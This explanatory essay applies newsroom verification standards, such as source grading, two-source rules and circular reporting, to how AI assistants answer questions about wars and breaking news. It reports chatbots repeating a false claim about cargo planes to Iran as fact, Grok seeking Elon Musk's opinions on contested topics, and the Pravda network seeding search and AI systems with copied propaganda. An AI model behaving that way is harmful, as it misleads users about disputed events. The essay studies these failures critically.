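# How AI systems should report unverified and contested claims: newsroom verification standards applied to AI answers

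## What newsrooms mean by verification and how an AI assistant answers a news question

An AI assistant is a chatbot or search summary that answers questions in prose. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. People sometimes ask assistants about wars and crises while the facts are still coming in, such as who fired, how many people died or whether a video is real. Reporters face the same problem daily, and their rules are to check claims before printing them as fact, name the source of claims they could not check, and correct errors. Whether those rules could also define honest behaviour for an AI assistant depends partly on how it arrives at an answer, which differs from reporting more than the finished text suggests.

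A small but growing share of people get news from AI chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10% worldwide, up from 7% in 2025. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of all respondents call AI their main source of news. Use doubled within a year in Greece (to 12%) and South Korea (to 14%), but the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) lists the US, the UK, France and Germany among the countries with no increase.

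Other surveys give different figures, mostly because they ask a different question. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports 9% across six countries, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), from the British media regulator Ofcom, covers the past month instead of the past week. Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, gives Ofcom's figures as 21% of 5,397 adults and 37% of those aged 25 to 34. In the US, the Pew Research Center found in August 2025 that 75% of adults never got news from chatbots and another 16% rarely did. These figures exclude people who come across an AI answer without seeking one. In Simon's survey, 57% had seen or used an AI answer in a search engine in the past week, though that covers searches of every kind.

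In Simon's data, 72% of people who use AI for news trust the answers. The Reuters Institute found that among chatbot news users in 45 markets, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% ask for the latest news and 33% ask how reliable a news source is. Those who ask about a source's reliability are relying on the chatbot for part of the verification.

### Verification and "due accuracy"

Verification means checking a claim against evidence before presenting it as fact. The American journalists Kovach and Rosenstiel, in *The Essence of Journalism Is a Discipline of Verification*, think it separates journalism from entertainment, propaganda, fiction and art. Their argument starts from a confusion over the word "objectivity", which they say originally applied to a reporter's method rather than to the reporter. In their account, the people who first demanded objectivity took reporters' bias for granted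 and wanted a consistent, open method of testing information, so that the bias would do less damage to accuracy.

On this view, the neutral voice of news writing is only a device for signalling that the text was produced by a method. Without the method, the voice is "a veneer covering something hollow". A language model can produce the neutral voice on any subject, whether or not anyone has checked anything. So when a model writes, a neutral tone is very weak evidence of care, even though readers may take it as a sign of care.

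Kovach and Rosenstiel reduce the discipline of verification to five rules: never add anything that wasn't there, never deceive the audience, be open about methods and motives, rely on your own reporting, and exercise humility. A developer could try to build an assistant that follows most of these. The rule about relying on your own reporting is harder to apply, because an assistant that answers from its training and from web pages does no reporting.

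The five rules don't specify how much checking is enough, but British broadcasting rules give a rough standard. The code of Ofcom (2019) requires broadcasters to report news "with due accuracy". It explains "due" only in connection with impartiality, where it means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. What counts as adequate can vary with the audience's likely expectations and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled the content. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025), which confirm that the news rules cover the BBC's UK services, apply the same explanation to accuracy and add that the requirement is higher for matters of particular public interest. The European Audiovisual Observatory gives the same definition in its summary of an Ofcom ruling. A death toll from an air strike therefore requires more precision and care than a film star's age, though the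 standard does not excuse getting either wrong.

The part of this idea about subject matter would carry over to an assistant quite easily, since a developer could require more checking for a question about an air strike than for one about a film star. Audience expectations are harder to carry over. A viewer who turns on a rolling news channel knows what sort of programme it is and can adjust, but an assistant presents recipes and reports of massacres in the same window and in much the same tone.

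### Four states of a claim

A hypothetical example shows the states a claim can be in after checking. Suppose an explosion hits a bus station in a besieged town.

- **Established:** the explosion happened. Reporters from two news agencies have stood in the wreckage, and satellite pictures show the roof gone.
- **Unverified:** 43 people died. The director of the local hospital gives that number, no reporter has been able to reach the morgue, and nobody disputes the figure.
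- **Contested:** army artillery caused the explosion. The town's defenders say so, and the army says that one of the defenders' own rockets fell short.
- **Shown to be false:** a widely shared photograph of a burning bus depicts the attack. The picture comes from a road accident in another country three years earlier.

An unverified claim is one that a named party has not been able to confirm, so it may still be true. A contested claim is one that an identifiable party denies or answers with a rival account, whatever the evidence shows. A claim can be one without the other. The hospital's figure is unverified, but nobody disputes it, while the cause of the explosion is probably both unverified and contested in the first hours.

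If investigators dig shell fragments out of the station floor, match them to a gun that only the army owns, and work out the firing position from three videos, the army's responsibility is no longer in serious doubt. It is still contested if the army keeps denying it, but a writer who reports only that the two sides disagree misleads the reader, even though the report is accurate. Ofcom tells broadcasters in its guidance to take care before making unequivocal statements about contentious issues, but its examples are statistical findings and ambiguous remarks by politicians, which are different from physical facts that one side finds inconvenient.

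Corroboration is support for a claim from a second source that does not depend on the first. A gravedigger's own count would corroborate the hospital's count of 43 deaths, but a newspaper report that quotes the hospital would not. Attribution means telling the reader who makes a claim. A careful reporter can write "Forty-three people died, the hospital's director said" without knowing how many people died, provided that the director said it.

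### Unverified by whom

The definition of an unverified claim refers to a stated party, but writers often leave the party out. "Unverified" can then mean that nobody has confirmed the claim, that the outlet has not confirmed it, or that the AI system did not run a search and may not have been able to.

A writer who says that nobody has confirmed a claim is describing the work of every reporter, investigator and aid agency who might have checked it, so the writer needs to have looked for confirmation first. A newspaper that says it could not independently verify a figure speaks only for itself, and implies that someone on its staff tried. An assistant that ran no search has learned nothing about the evidence for or against the claim.

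Suppose a user asks an assistant without web access whether a ceasefire collapsed this morning. The assistant can accurately answer, "I have no way to check this." "Reports of a collapse are unverified" sounds just as careful, but it implies that nobody has confirmed the reports. That may be wrong, since a dozen correspondents may have watched the shelling resume. The assistant can avoid this error by saying who has not confirmed the claim and what they did to try.

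### From the question to the answer

Which of these statements an assistant can truthfully make depends on how it produced its answer. A model's training data ends at a certain date, called the training cut-off, so it doesn't include today's news.

For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues put 2,100 questions to six assistants over fourteen days in February 2026. The questions, each with five answer options, came from articles published the same day by six regional BBC services, including the Arabic, Hindi and Russian ones. With web search on, accuracy ranged from 69% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In a separate comparison, turning search off reduced accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%.

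The models did surprisingly well on events they had no record of, given that blind guessing would have scored 20%. Some questions asked about older facts that an article happened to mention, such as when a Turkish district had separated from its neighbour, and the rest of the gain presumably came from choosing plausible answers. Guessing this way does no harm in a multiple-choice test, but in a chat a plausible guess reads exactly like a report. Reporters also have background knowledge and hunches, but they use them to decide whom to call.

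Next, something has to trigger a search. Depending on the product, this can be the user, the model, or a rule the developer has set for that type of question. A developer can also decide that some questions should get no AI answer. Google does this with AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When the Reuters Institute tested queries in the UK about the Iran war, those directly about the latest news returned a row of articles by news organisations and no AI summary, while more contextual ones did get a summary. Google seems to have decided that it is better to send people to the reporting for breaking news. A reporter, by contrast, always has to find out what happened before answering a question about this morning's events.

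The search returns pages, and the software passes text from some of them to the model. Suzgun and colleagues trace over 70% of all errors to the assistant finding the wrong page or no relevant page; once a model had a correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer. Scores were lowest in Hindi, at 79% against 89% to 91% elsewhere, apparently because assistants used English-language pages that gave different details, not because the models understood Hindi poorly. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The BBC is also unusually easy to find on the web, so results would plausibly be worse for a war covered mostly by small local outlets.

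The widest gap between an AI assistant and a reporter is that the assistant's research normally ends with something somebody else has published. Even a perfect search would not narrow that gap. *The Elements of Journalism*, a Nieman Reports review of Kovach and Rosenstiel's book, includes a story about a correspondent who was minutes away from a live report and needed to know when a defendant would be eligible for parole. She sent a young woman to find out. The young woman made some calls, came back with an answer and, when asked for the source, proudly named the local newspaper. The correspondent sent her back to call court sources with direct knowledge of the case.

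The model then writes the summary, drawing on the question, the fetched text and what it learned in training. The prose itself does not show where each sentence came from, which makes the rule "never add anything that was not there" hard to enforce. A reporter has notes, and an editor can point to any sentence and ask how the reporter knows it. When Suzgun and colleagues had the assistants write out their answers to one day's questions instead of choosing from a list, accuracy fell by 11% to 13% for the best systems and by 16% to 17% on average. An answer can also repeat an outdated label. If reporters could not verify a death toll for a morning article and aid workers confirmed it at noon, an evening answer based on that article may still call the toll unverified.

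A false premise in the question can also lead to a wrong answer. When the researchers added a subtly false premise to some questions, models that had scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored between 19% and 70%. The most susceptible model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Questions about a war probably contain false premises every day, because people half-remember things and repeat rumours. If someone asked a reporter why the army shelled the bus station, the reporter would first want to know whether the army had shelled it.

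Finally, the assistant adds links. A link under a sentence looks like attribution, but it identifies a page rather than who is making the claim. Suzgun and colleagues point out that a model can answer correctly while citing an irrelevant or wrong page. They also found that different assistants drew on noticeably different pools of sources for the same events, which a user of one assistant cannot see.

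How much the links help depends on whether people follow them. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents always or often click through from AI to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The gap is less dramatic than it looks because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so the 4% is nearly half of them, if they report their habits accurately. People who click through from AI are more likely than users of search or social media to say that they want to verify the news or find out more about its source.

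## What AI developers' published rules say about uncertain and disputed claims

More than half of the people who use chatbots for news don't regularly open the original source, so the answer itself has to show how well supported a claim is. Some AI developers have published relevant rules, but these cover every kind of conversation and mention news only occasionally.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the most detailed of the published rules. It sets out how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, partly through short sample exchanges labeled as compliant or as violations. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two updates since the version of October 27, 2025, one in December 2025 and one on August 18, 2026. The August update clarifies what assistants should do about false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

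Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic released the text on January 21, uses it directly in training, and has moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles.

Both are statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the rules as a target.

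### OpenAI: say so when it matters

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that an assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The duty grows with the uncertainty and with the harm a wrong answer could cause. Someone planning to drive to a border crossing who asks whether the road there is under fire should therefore get a much plainer warning than someone who is just curious.

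OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "likely" or "reportedly", that makes a statement less certain. OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty.

The ranking puts outcomes in order but doesn't specify how much better each is than the next, so a model can't use it to work out how sure it must be before dropping the hedge. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *g* the benefit of stating a right answer confidently instead of hedging it, and *d* the extra damage from stating a wrong answer confidently. Dropping the hedge is better on average when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*, or when *p* is greater than *d* / (*g* + *d*). If the extra damage is nine times the benefit,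 the model should be more than 90% sure. If the two are equal, it only needs to be more than 50% sure, which is far too low a threshold for reporting an air strike. OpenAI leaves the relative weight of benefit and damage to the model's judgement.

In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation, though neither company has announced anything. OpenAI approves an answer that mentions reports of Acme's interest, suggests some reasons and adds that there has been no official confirmation. It rejects one answer that states Acme's reasons as fact and another that only calls the acquisition speculation. A news editor would probably agree with both rejections but also send back the approved answer, at least in the abridged form that OpenAI prints. That answer doesn't identify the reports or show which reasons came from them and which the model may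 have added.

OpenAI wants the model to search for information about events after its training cut-off. In an example about the population of Paraguay, the good answer comes from a web search and includes a date, while the bad one presents a 2022 census figure as current. OpenAI also says that when confidence in an answer is low, the model should look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently. It should leave out uncertain details that the answer doesn't need.

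The default on disputed questions is an objective point of view. The assistant should describe the significant views fairly and give each one space in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, with citations "when appropriate". Acceptance and evidence usually agree in science, but in a war a government may persuade most of its population of an account that the physical evidence contradicts.

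Users and companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override much of this, whereas a newspaper's advertisers can't override its rule on checking facts. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. The rules on objectivity and on not lying are at "user" level, so explicit instructions from a user or such a company can override them. OpenAI accepts, for example, that a company may have the model argue against affirmative action to users who don't know about the instruction. The rule on expressing uncertainty is only a "guideline", which context alone can override. In ChatGPT, OpenAI forbids third-party customisation that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

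### Anthropic: calibration and non-deception

Anthropic relies less on sample cases. An unofficial guide, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, sums up Anthropic's honesty standard as being truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive and non-manipulative, and avoiding "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

An AI assistant is calibrated when its stated certainty matches how often its claims prove true. If it calls a hundred claims 80% likely, about eighty of them should be true. Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to base that confidence on evidence and reasoning, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. This is useful in wartime, when the government body is often part of one of the warring sides.

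Under the principle of non-deception, Claude should not lie or create a false impression through selective emphasis, misleading implication or technically true statements. For example, "Officials say the strike hit a weapons store" is technically true if they said it, but it would still deceive the reader if Claude had found footage of a burning school and left it out.

The constitution also says Claude should meet the standards of conscientious professionals in the work it takes on. When it helps a journalist, for example, it should handle sourcing and fact-checking as an exemplary journalist would. That is the closest either company comes to adopting newsroom rules wholesale, but it is a single example, names no code, and concerns only helping journalists. The same standard arguably ought to apply when a member of the public asks Claude about a strike, since Claude is then supplying the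 news itself, but the example does not establish that.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Mention it when it would or should affect what the user does; use everyday words, and percentages only on request | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has |
| Disputed questions | Describe significant views in proportion to acceptance and evidence; avoid false neutrality | Give balanced information on contested questions; state clear evidence plainly |
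| Naming sources | Rely on reliable sources; cite them "when appropriate" | Be sceptical of unreliable websites; source as a good journalist would when helping one |
| Events after the training cut-off | Search, and date the information | Acknowledge a lack of knowledge where it is relevant |

### xAI: distrust of the media

xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, has published instructions of another kind. They are system prompts, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. A developer can change a system prompt without retraining the model, as Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI explained to Fortune (2025), and in July 2025 xAI did so several times.

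In an earlier prompt, xAI had instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In the version Fortune described on July 8, xAI told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI added an instruction on July 11 to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", then returned to a previous prompt on July 15.

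For contentious topics, xAI also told Grok 4 to look for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders", which sounds a lot like a newsroom rule. But The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes logs in which Grok, when asked about abortion or immigration, searched for the opinions of xAI's founder, Elon Musk, though nothing in the prompt told it to. xAI responded by adding a line that required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The prompt changed often within two weeks and may well have changed again since. The episode is a reason not to infer an assistant's behaviour from its published instructions.

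### A strike with one official source

Suppose that at 6:40 a.m. the defence ministry of a country at war announces online that an enemy missile has hit a clinic in a border town and killed 12 people. No reporter has reached the town, there is no video, and the enemy has not commented. Three news sites have repeated the ministry's message. At 8:00 a.m. someone asks an AI assistant, "Did they bomb the clinic?" The claim is unverified, but no one has contested it yet.

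Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should search instead of answering from its training. It should address the question, because OpenAI doesn't allow a model to avoid a topic merely for being sensitive. It should not answer with a flat yes or dismiss the report as speculation. If the user then asks "Why did they bomb the clinic?", the August 2026 guidance on unsupported premises presumably applies.

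The Acme answer doesn't fit this case, though, because its warning is that official confirmation is missing, and here the only source is official. An assistant that followed its pattern could write that officials have confirmed the strike, which would be narrowly accurate but quite misleading, because the officials belong to one side of the war. OpenAI does forbid withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, so an assistant that identifies the ministry's interest as such information should mention it.

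OpenAI's advice on numbers also causes problems. OpenAI tells models to use approximate terms, round numbers or ranges when they are unsure of a quantity, and criticizes an answer that gives exactly 127 extinct species of large animals. A model that followed this advice for the clinic would report "about a dozen dead". A reporter would keep the 12 and attribute it to the ministry, because the ministry announced exactly 12 and people may later want to compare that figure with a count of the graves.

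Developers also face some pressure to include fewer caveats. OpenAI's release notes for a March 2026 ChatGPT model list a reduction in unnecessary caveats among the improvements. Users get tired of caveats, and many are useless. But a model trained to write fewer of them has to be able to distinguish the useless ones from those an answer needs, such as "Nobody outside the ministry has confirmed this" in an answer about the clinic.

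Under Anthropic's rules, Claude would have to judge how likely the strike is and choose words to match. It could give the ministry's statement little weight if the ministry had a poor record. If Claude thought the strike 85% likely, "probably, yes" would meet the calibration requirement. The ban on misleading implication is a reason to add that the claim rests on one message, and the standard of an exemplary journalist, if it applies, would require Claude to add this.

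Grok's instruction to find sources for all parties is useful here because it would lead the model to look for a statement from the enemy. The warning about secondary sources is less useful, because a model that avoids them will prefer the primary source, which here is the ministry's own post. If one of the three news sites had called a nurse at the clinic, its article would be much better evidence than the post.

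Google seems to avoid such questions in its search engine by showing articles instead of an AI summary for breaking news. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does this, and neither tells its model whether one official source is enough.

### Honesty about belief and accuracy about evidence

Many of the gaps in the developers' rules arise because their honesty rules are largely about whether a model states what it believes, in whatever sense a model has beliefs. Newsroom rules are mainly about whether the available evidence supports what a reporter writes.

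An assistant can meet the requirement to report its belief honestly without meeting the requirement to describe the evidence accurately, and vice versa. For example, it might give a ministry's claim that a missile hit a clinic an 85% chance of being true because similar reports in its training data mostly turned out to be true. "Probably, yes" is then honest about its belief, but the reader will likely take it as a description of the current evidence, which is one message from a combatant. "The ministry says a missile hit the clinic, and no one else has confirmed it" can be an accurate account of the evidence even if the assistant privately thinks the ministry made the story up.

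An editor can check a sentence about the evidence by opening the ministry's post and looking for other reports, but nobody can look up a model's belief in the same way. Researchers can measure calibration only over many answers that have since been shown to be right or wrong, so even good calibration can't show a reader whether a particular answer is wrong. OpenAI's list of the causes of uncertainty includes a model's lack of information, outdated information and private facts, but it doesn't separate facts the model has failed to find from facts no outsider has established.

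There is a decent case for letting an assistant state its own estimate anyway. Someone deciding whether to drive through the town wants a judgement, and an assistant that only attributes the claim may leave out relevant knowledge. If the ministry has announced ten such strikes this year and eight of the announcements proved false, the reader needs to know more than that the ministry has announced another. In that case, though, the assistant can report the ministry's record, which is evidence the reader can check. Most of what is valuable in a model's belief can probably be turned into evidence like this. The rest is closer to a reporter's hunch, and an assistant that shares it should label it as its own estimate and put it after the evidence.

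### What the broadcasters ask for

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, starts from the finished answer. With the BBC it published the *News Integrity in AI Assistants* Toolkit (2025), which names four components of a good answer to a news question:

- **Accuracy:** whether the information is correct.
- **Context:** whether the assistant provides "all relevant and necessary information".
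- **Opinion and fact:** whether it is clear which of the two the assistant is giving.
- **Sourcing:** whether the assistant backs up its information with suitable sources.

EBU's *Workshop News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes itself as a tool for technology companies as well as newsrooms and researchers. It grew out of a study by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. The broadcasters' journalists used a common set of criteria to evaluate more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, 2025).

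The Toolkit is stricter than the developers on sourcing. It treats sourcing as necessary in any good answer about news, while OpenAI asks for citations when appropriate. The broadcasters have an interest in citations, because assistants summarise their work and a citation may send readers back to them, but the reader of the clinic story also needs the source.

The Toolkit also calls for more context than OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules do. Both companies forbid misleading omissions, but leaving out the ministry's poor record isn't deceptive if the model had no information about it. Under the Toolkit, the answer is still incomplete.

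The developers' concern about opinion is mostly with the model's own views. The broadcasters' question also covers opinions the assistant takes from its sources. If the ministry calls the strike "a deliberate act of terror", the explosion is a fact, the intention is an allegation, and "terror" is the ministry's description. An answer that repeats the phrase without attribution fails to distinguish the three, even if the model has no view of its own.

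The accuracy component is the hardest to apply to breaking news. At eight o'clock nobody can tell whether "A missile hit the clinic" is correct. A grader can check only whether the ministry said so and whether anyone else had confirmed it by then. None of the four components specifically covers uncertainty, so an assistant that stated the strike as fact could pass on accuracy if the ministry later proved right. Anthropic's demand for calibration would still count against that answer, while OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, taken alone, would rank it highest because it was confident and right.

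## How sources are judged and when a second source counts as confirmation

News organisations, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, give guidance on when one source is enough, although the "two-source rule" is more a habit with exceptions than a rule.

### One source or two

Reuters (2015) tells its reporters to cross-check information wherever possible, because two or more sources are better than one. They should weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. Reuters publishes news from a single unnamed source only in exceptional cases, when the information is credible and the source is trusted. The American news agency AP (2024) requires more than one source whenever the sources are unnamed, and holds stories while its reporters try to reach another source. AP makes a rare exception for an authoritative figure who gives information so detailed that nobody could question it.

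That exception would work poorly for an AI assistant. Detail is decent evidence when it comes from an official the reporter knows, who would suffer for lying, but anyone with a language model can now fabricate a detailed account in seconds.

Reporters don't need a second source for what they saw themselves. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* requires them to attribute any disputable fact that AP's own staff did not witness, gather or confirm. When the information comes from someone else, the Online News Association's *Sources* guide recommends asking how the source knows it and whether it is first-hand. Suppose two nurses tell a reporter that a missile hit their clinic. If one was in the building and the other heard about it from her, the reporter has one witness.

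The BBC's *Sourcing Text and Pictures*, an old in-house guide, sets a basic rule of two independent sources, with exceptions. A BBC correspondent is enough alone, and so is an AP report of a White House statement. The second exception is sensible because AP's report only has to establish that the White House made the statement, and would not be enough to establish that it was true. Similarly, the three news sites that repeated the defence ministry's message about the clinic are good evidence that the ministry issued it, but no evidence about the missile.

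Instructions for the BBC News website from the 2000s also call for great care and clear attribution with a report from a single agency. The BBC has since rewritten its guidelines, and the latest set took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

The old guide also expects editors to know things that readers couldn't work out from the page, such as that a particular Reuters correspondent is also the BBC's trusted stringer, or freelance reporter. An editor who knows this can trust the Reuters report more, and also knows to count that report and the stringer's copy as one source, where an outsider would count two.

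Unnamed sources make this problem worse. The reporter normally knows who they are, which is why the Online News Association's *Confidential sources* guide calls the word "anonymous" misleading. But an assistant that reads "a senior official said" in two newspapers can't tell whether both are quoting the same person.

The Canadian Journalism Foundation notes that several major newsroom codes are imprecise about the two-source rule, and that the two sources may now be two blogs. As an example of a single-source failure, it cites the New York Times's coverage before the Iraq war, when a reporter relied on a source who had a strong interest in regime change. A second source with the same interest would have satisfied a rule that requires only two sources.

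### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence officers use a more explicit system called the Admiralty code, after its origin in British naval intelligence. It rates the source of each report with a letter and the information with a number.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other, independent sources |
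| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record. The number depends on whether this particular report makes sense and agrees with what other sources have found. Officers assign the two separately because a source's record doesn't always predict whether a given report is true. A news agency with an excellent record that repeats an unverified death toll might get B6. A ministry that lies regularly might get E1 for reporting a strike that independent investigators have confirmed.

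A single combined grade would also hide what to do next. When a reliable source reports something improbable (B5), the obvious step is to ask how the source knows, but when an unreliable source reports something likely (E2), it is better to find another source.

F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a grade, not that there is reason for distrust, so neither is the bottom of its scale. An unknown account that posts the first video of an explosion is an F. An assistant that treated such accounts as E would dismiss many real witnesses.

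Anthropic's and xAI's warnings about unreliable websites and biased media concern only the letter. A model that relies only on these warnings may accept a reputable site's copy of the ministry's message too easily, and reject a nurse's account because she gave it to a disreputable site.

One weakness of the code is that its grades are words without agreed probabilities. Another is that an officer who trusts a source will be inclined to believe its reports, so the letter can easily influence the number. Reliability also varies by subject, so a ministry can be accurate about road closures but unreliable about civilian deaths.

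### What a second report is worth

The highest credibility grade requires independent confirmation, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that before any reports arrive, the probability that a missile hit the clinic is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a report of a strike is four times as likely to appear if the strike happened as if it did not. By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by 4.

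- **One report:** 1/4 × 4 = 1, which is even odds, or 50%.
- **Three independent reports:** 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, which is odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.
- **One report and two copies of it:** 1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1, which is still 50%.

The copies multiply the odds by 1 because the sites that made them would have copied a false report just as readily.

These figures assume that the factor of 4 is right. It would be close to 1 for a ministry that announces strikes whether or not they happen. They also assume that the three independent sources don't tend to make the same mistakes, and that the copying sites did no checking. If an editor called the town and would have dropped the story had it been false, that site's version adds some evidence. The calculation also has to include reports that disagree, which a search for "missile hits clinic" may not return.

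Many real sources are only partly independent. Three doctors might each have seen some of the wounded but rely on the same admissions book for the total. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a standard formula for such cases. If errors follow a normal distribution and the correlation between any two sources' errors is *ρ*, *k* sources count as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three doctors count as 1.5 independent sources. In the example above, they would multiply the odds by 4 to the power of 1.5, which is 8, giving odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

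The best current models can do this kind of calculation almost perfectly. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that gave three reports each. They told the models how often a report was right and how strongly errors in reports from the same source were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two puzzles. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted reports from the same source. When all three were bound to be right or wrong together, it gave them nearly as much weight as three independent reports.

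The researchers also tried to fix this by telling the models to count only the first report from each source. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly and did worse wherever later reports contained new information. An assistant would lose evidence in the same way if it counted each hospital as one source even when several of its staff had seen the wounded separately.

In a smaller test, the researchers described the dependence in words but withheld the numbers. Opus matched the exact figure in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435, though no method could have matched it every time without the numbers. Search results don't come with even a verbal description, so an assistant has to work out which reports depend on which.

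### Repetition that looks like confirmation

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, self-described open-source analysts posted that Chinese cargo planes had landed in Iran. *Chinese arms flights to Iran claims false, based on misread flight data* summarises a check by France 24, which found that the claim was based on misread flight-tracking data. The planes' listed destination was Luxembourg.

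The story spread anyway. China-Global South Project's *Chinese Cargo Planes Secretly Ferrying Supplies to Iran, Claim Online Sleuths* carried it with a note that it might or might not be true. A report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, links to articles about mystery planes on the sites of the Telegraph and Australia's news.com.au. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots whether flight data showed that China had sent planes carrying military aid, and six repeated the claim as fact.

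According to NewsGuard's *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War*, DeepSeek's chatbot argued that the planes "were never observed entering European airspace". Tracking sites often lose aircraft in regions with few receivers, so a missing track is weak evidence about where a plane landed. Meta's chatbot cited "flight data from tracking websites" and then added "according to reports", as if the reports were further evidence. A journalist who asked each outlet how it knew would have learned that they all relied on the same few screenshots.

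This is circular reporting, in which a claim passes from one outlet to the next until each can cite the others. Fact-checks can have the same flaw. Michigan Public (2025) describes a study by the research group DFRLab of more than 100,000 posts in which X users asked Grok about the first three days of that war. When they asked it to check a fact, Grok referred to Community Notes, the corrections that other X users write. A note counts as a second source only if its writer looked at something other than the reports already in circulation.

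Copying is common in ordinary news too, mostly for legitimate reasons. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. In a labelled sample of matched pairs, the most common reasons were a shared agency story, common ownership and syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the 200,000 articles were only about 28% of the collection and the search missed many near-copies in the rest.

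AI assistants may cite several copies of one source side by side. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, the search assistant of the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had passed a correctness check, but 85 cited several pages that were not independent support because they traced back to the same origin. A reader who saw three links under a sentence would reasonably take them for three sources.

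Propagandists can deliberately make one source look like many. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, and some researchers suspect the operators are targeting search engines and AI systems instead. If sixty of the sites carry the same Telegram post, software that counts pages will count sixty reports.

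Such a network probably matters most on subjects that nobody else has written about. Suppose it publishes a story about a secret weapons laboratory in a small Ukrainian town. No reporter will have written that the laboratory doesn't exist, because nobody had a reason to. A search then returns only propaganda that repeats the claim. Blocking the known sites would help until someone else repeats the story. A more durable defence is for the assistant to notice that every page has the same origin and tell the user that it found no independent reporting.

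The assistant should not treat independent outlets' silence on a story as a denial. The EBU and BBC's Toolkit lists this among the errors in AI answers. An outlet may be silent because it has no staff nearby, is still checking, or never heard the claim. The assistant may also have missed the outlet's report.

A source's silence can also be evidence, and its strength can be calculated with the same arithmetic. Suppose the probability of a strike on the clinic is 50%, and a local radio station would have reported a real strike by now with 90% probability and would never report a false one. Its silence multiplies the odds of a strike by 0.1, which lowers the probability to 9%. If a foreign newspaper would have reported a real strike by now with only 10% probability, its silence multiplies the odds by 0.9 and lowers the probability only to 47%. Neither outlet has denied the strike, so an assistant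 should write that it found no report from the station.

### Which sources models believe when documents conflict

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether repetition can sway models when researchers control everything else. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 openly available models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the source label shifted the model's answer. They used 7,440 pairs, in both orders.

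The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, and put private individuals and social media users last. This ranking covers the reliability of the source but not the credibility of the particular claim. In a war, it would favour a government ministry's account over a nurse's.

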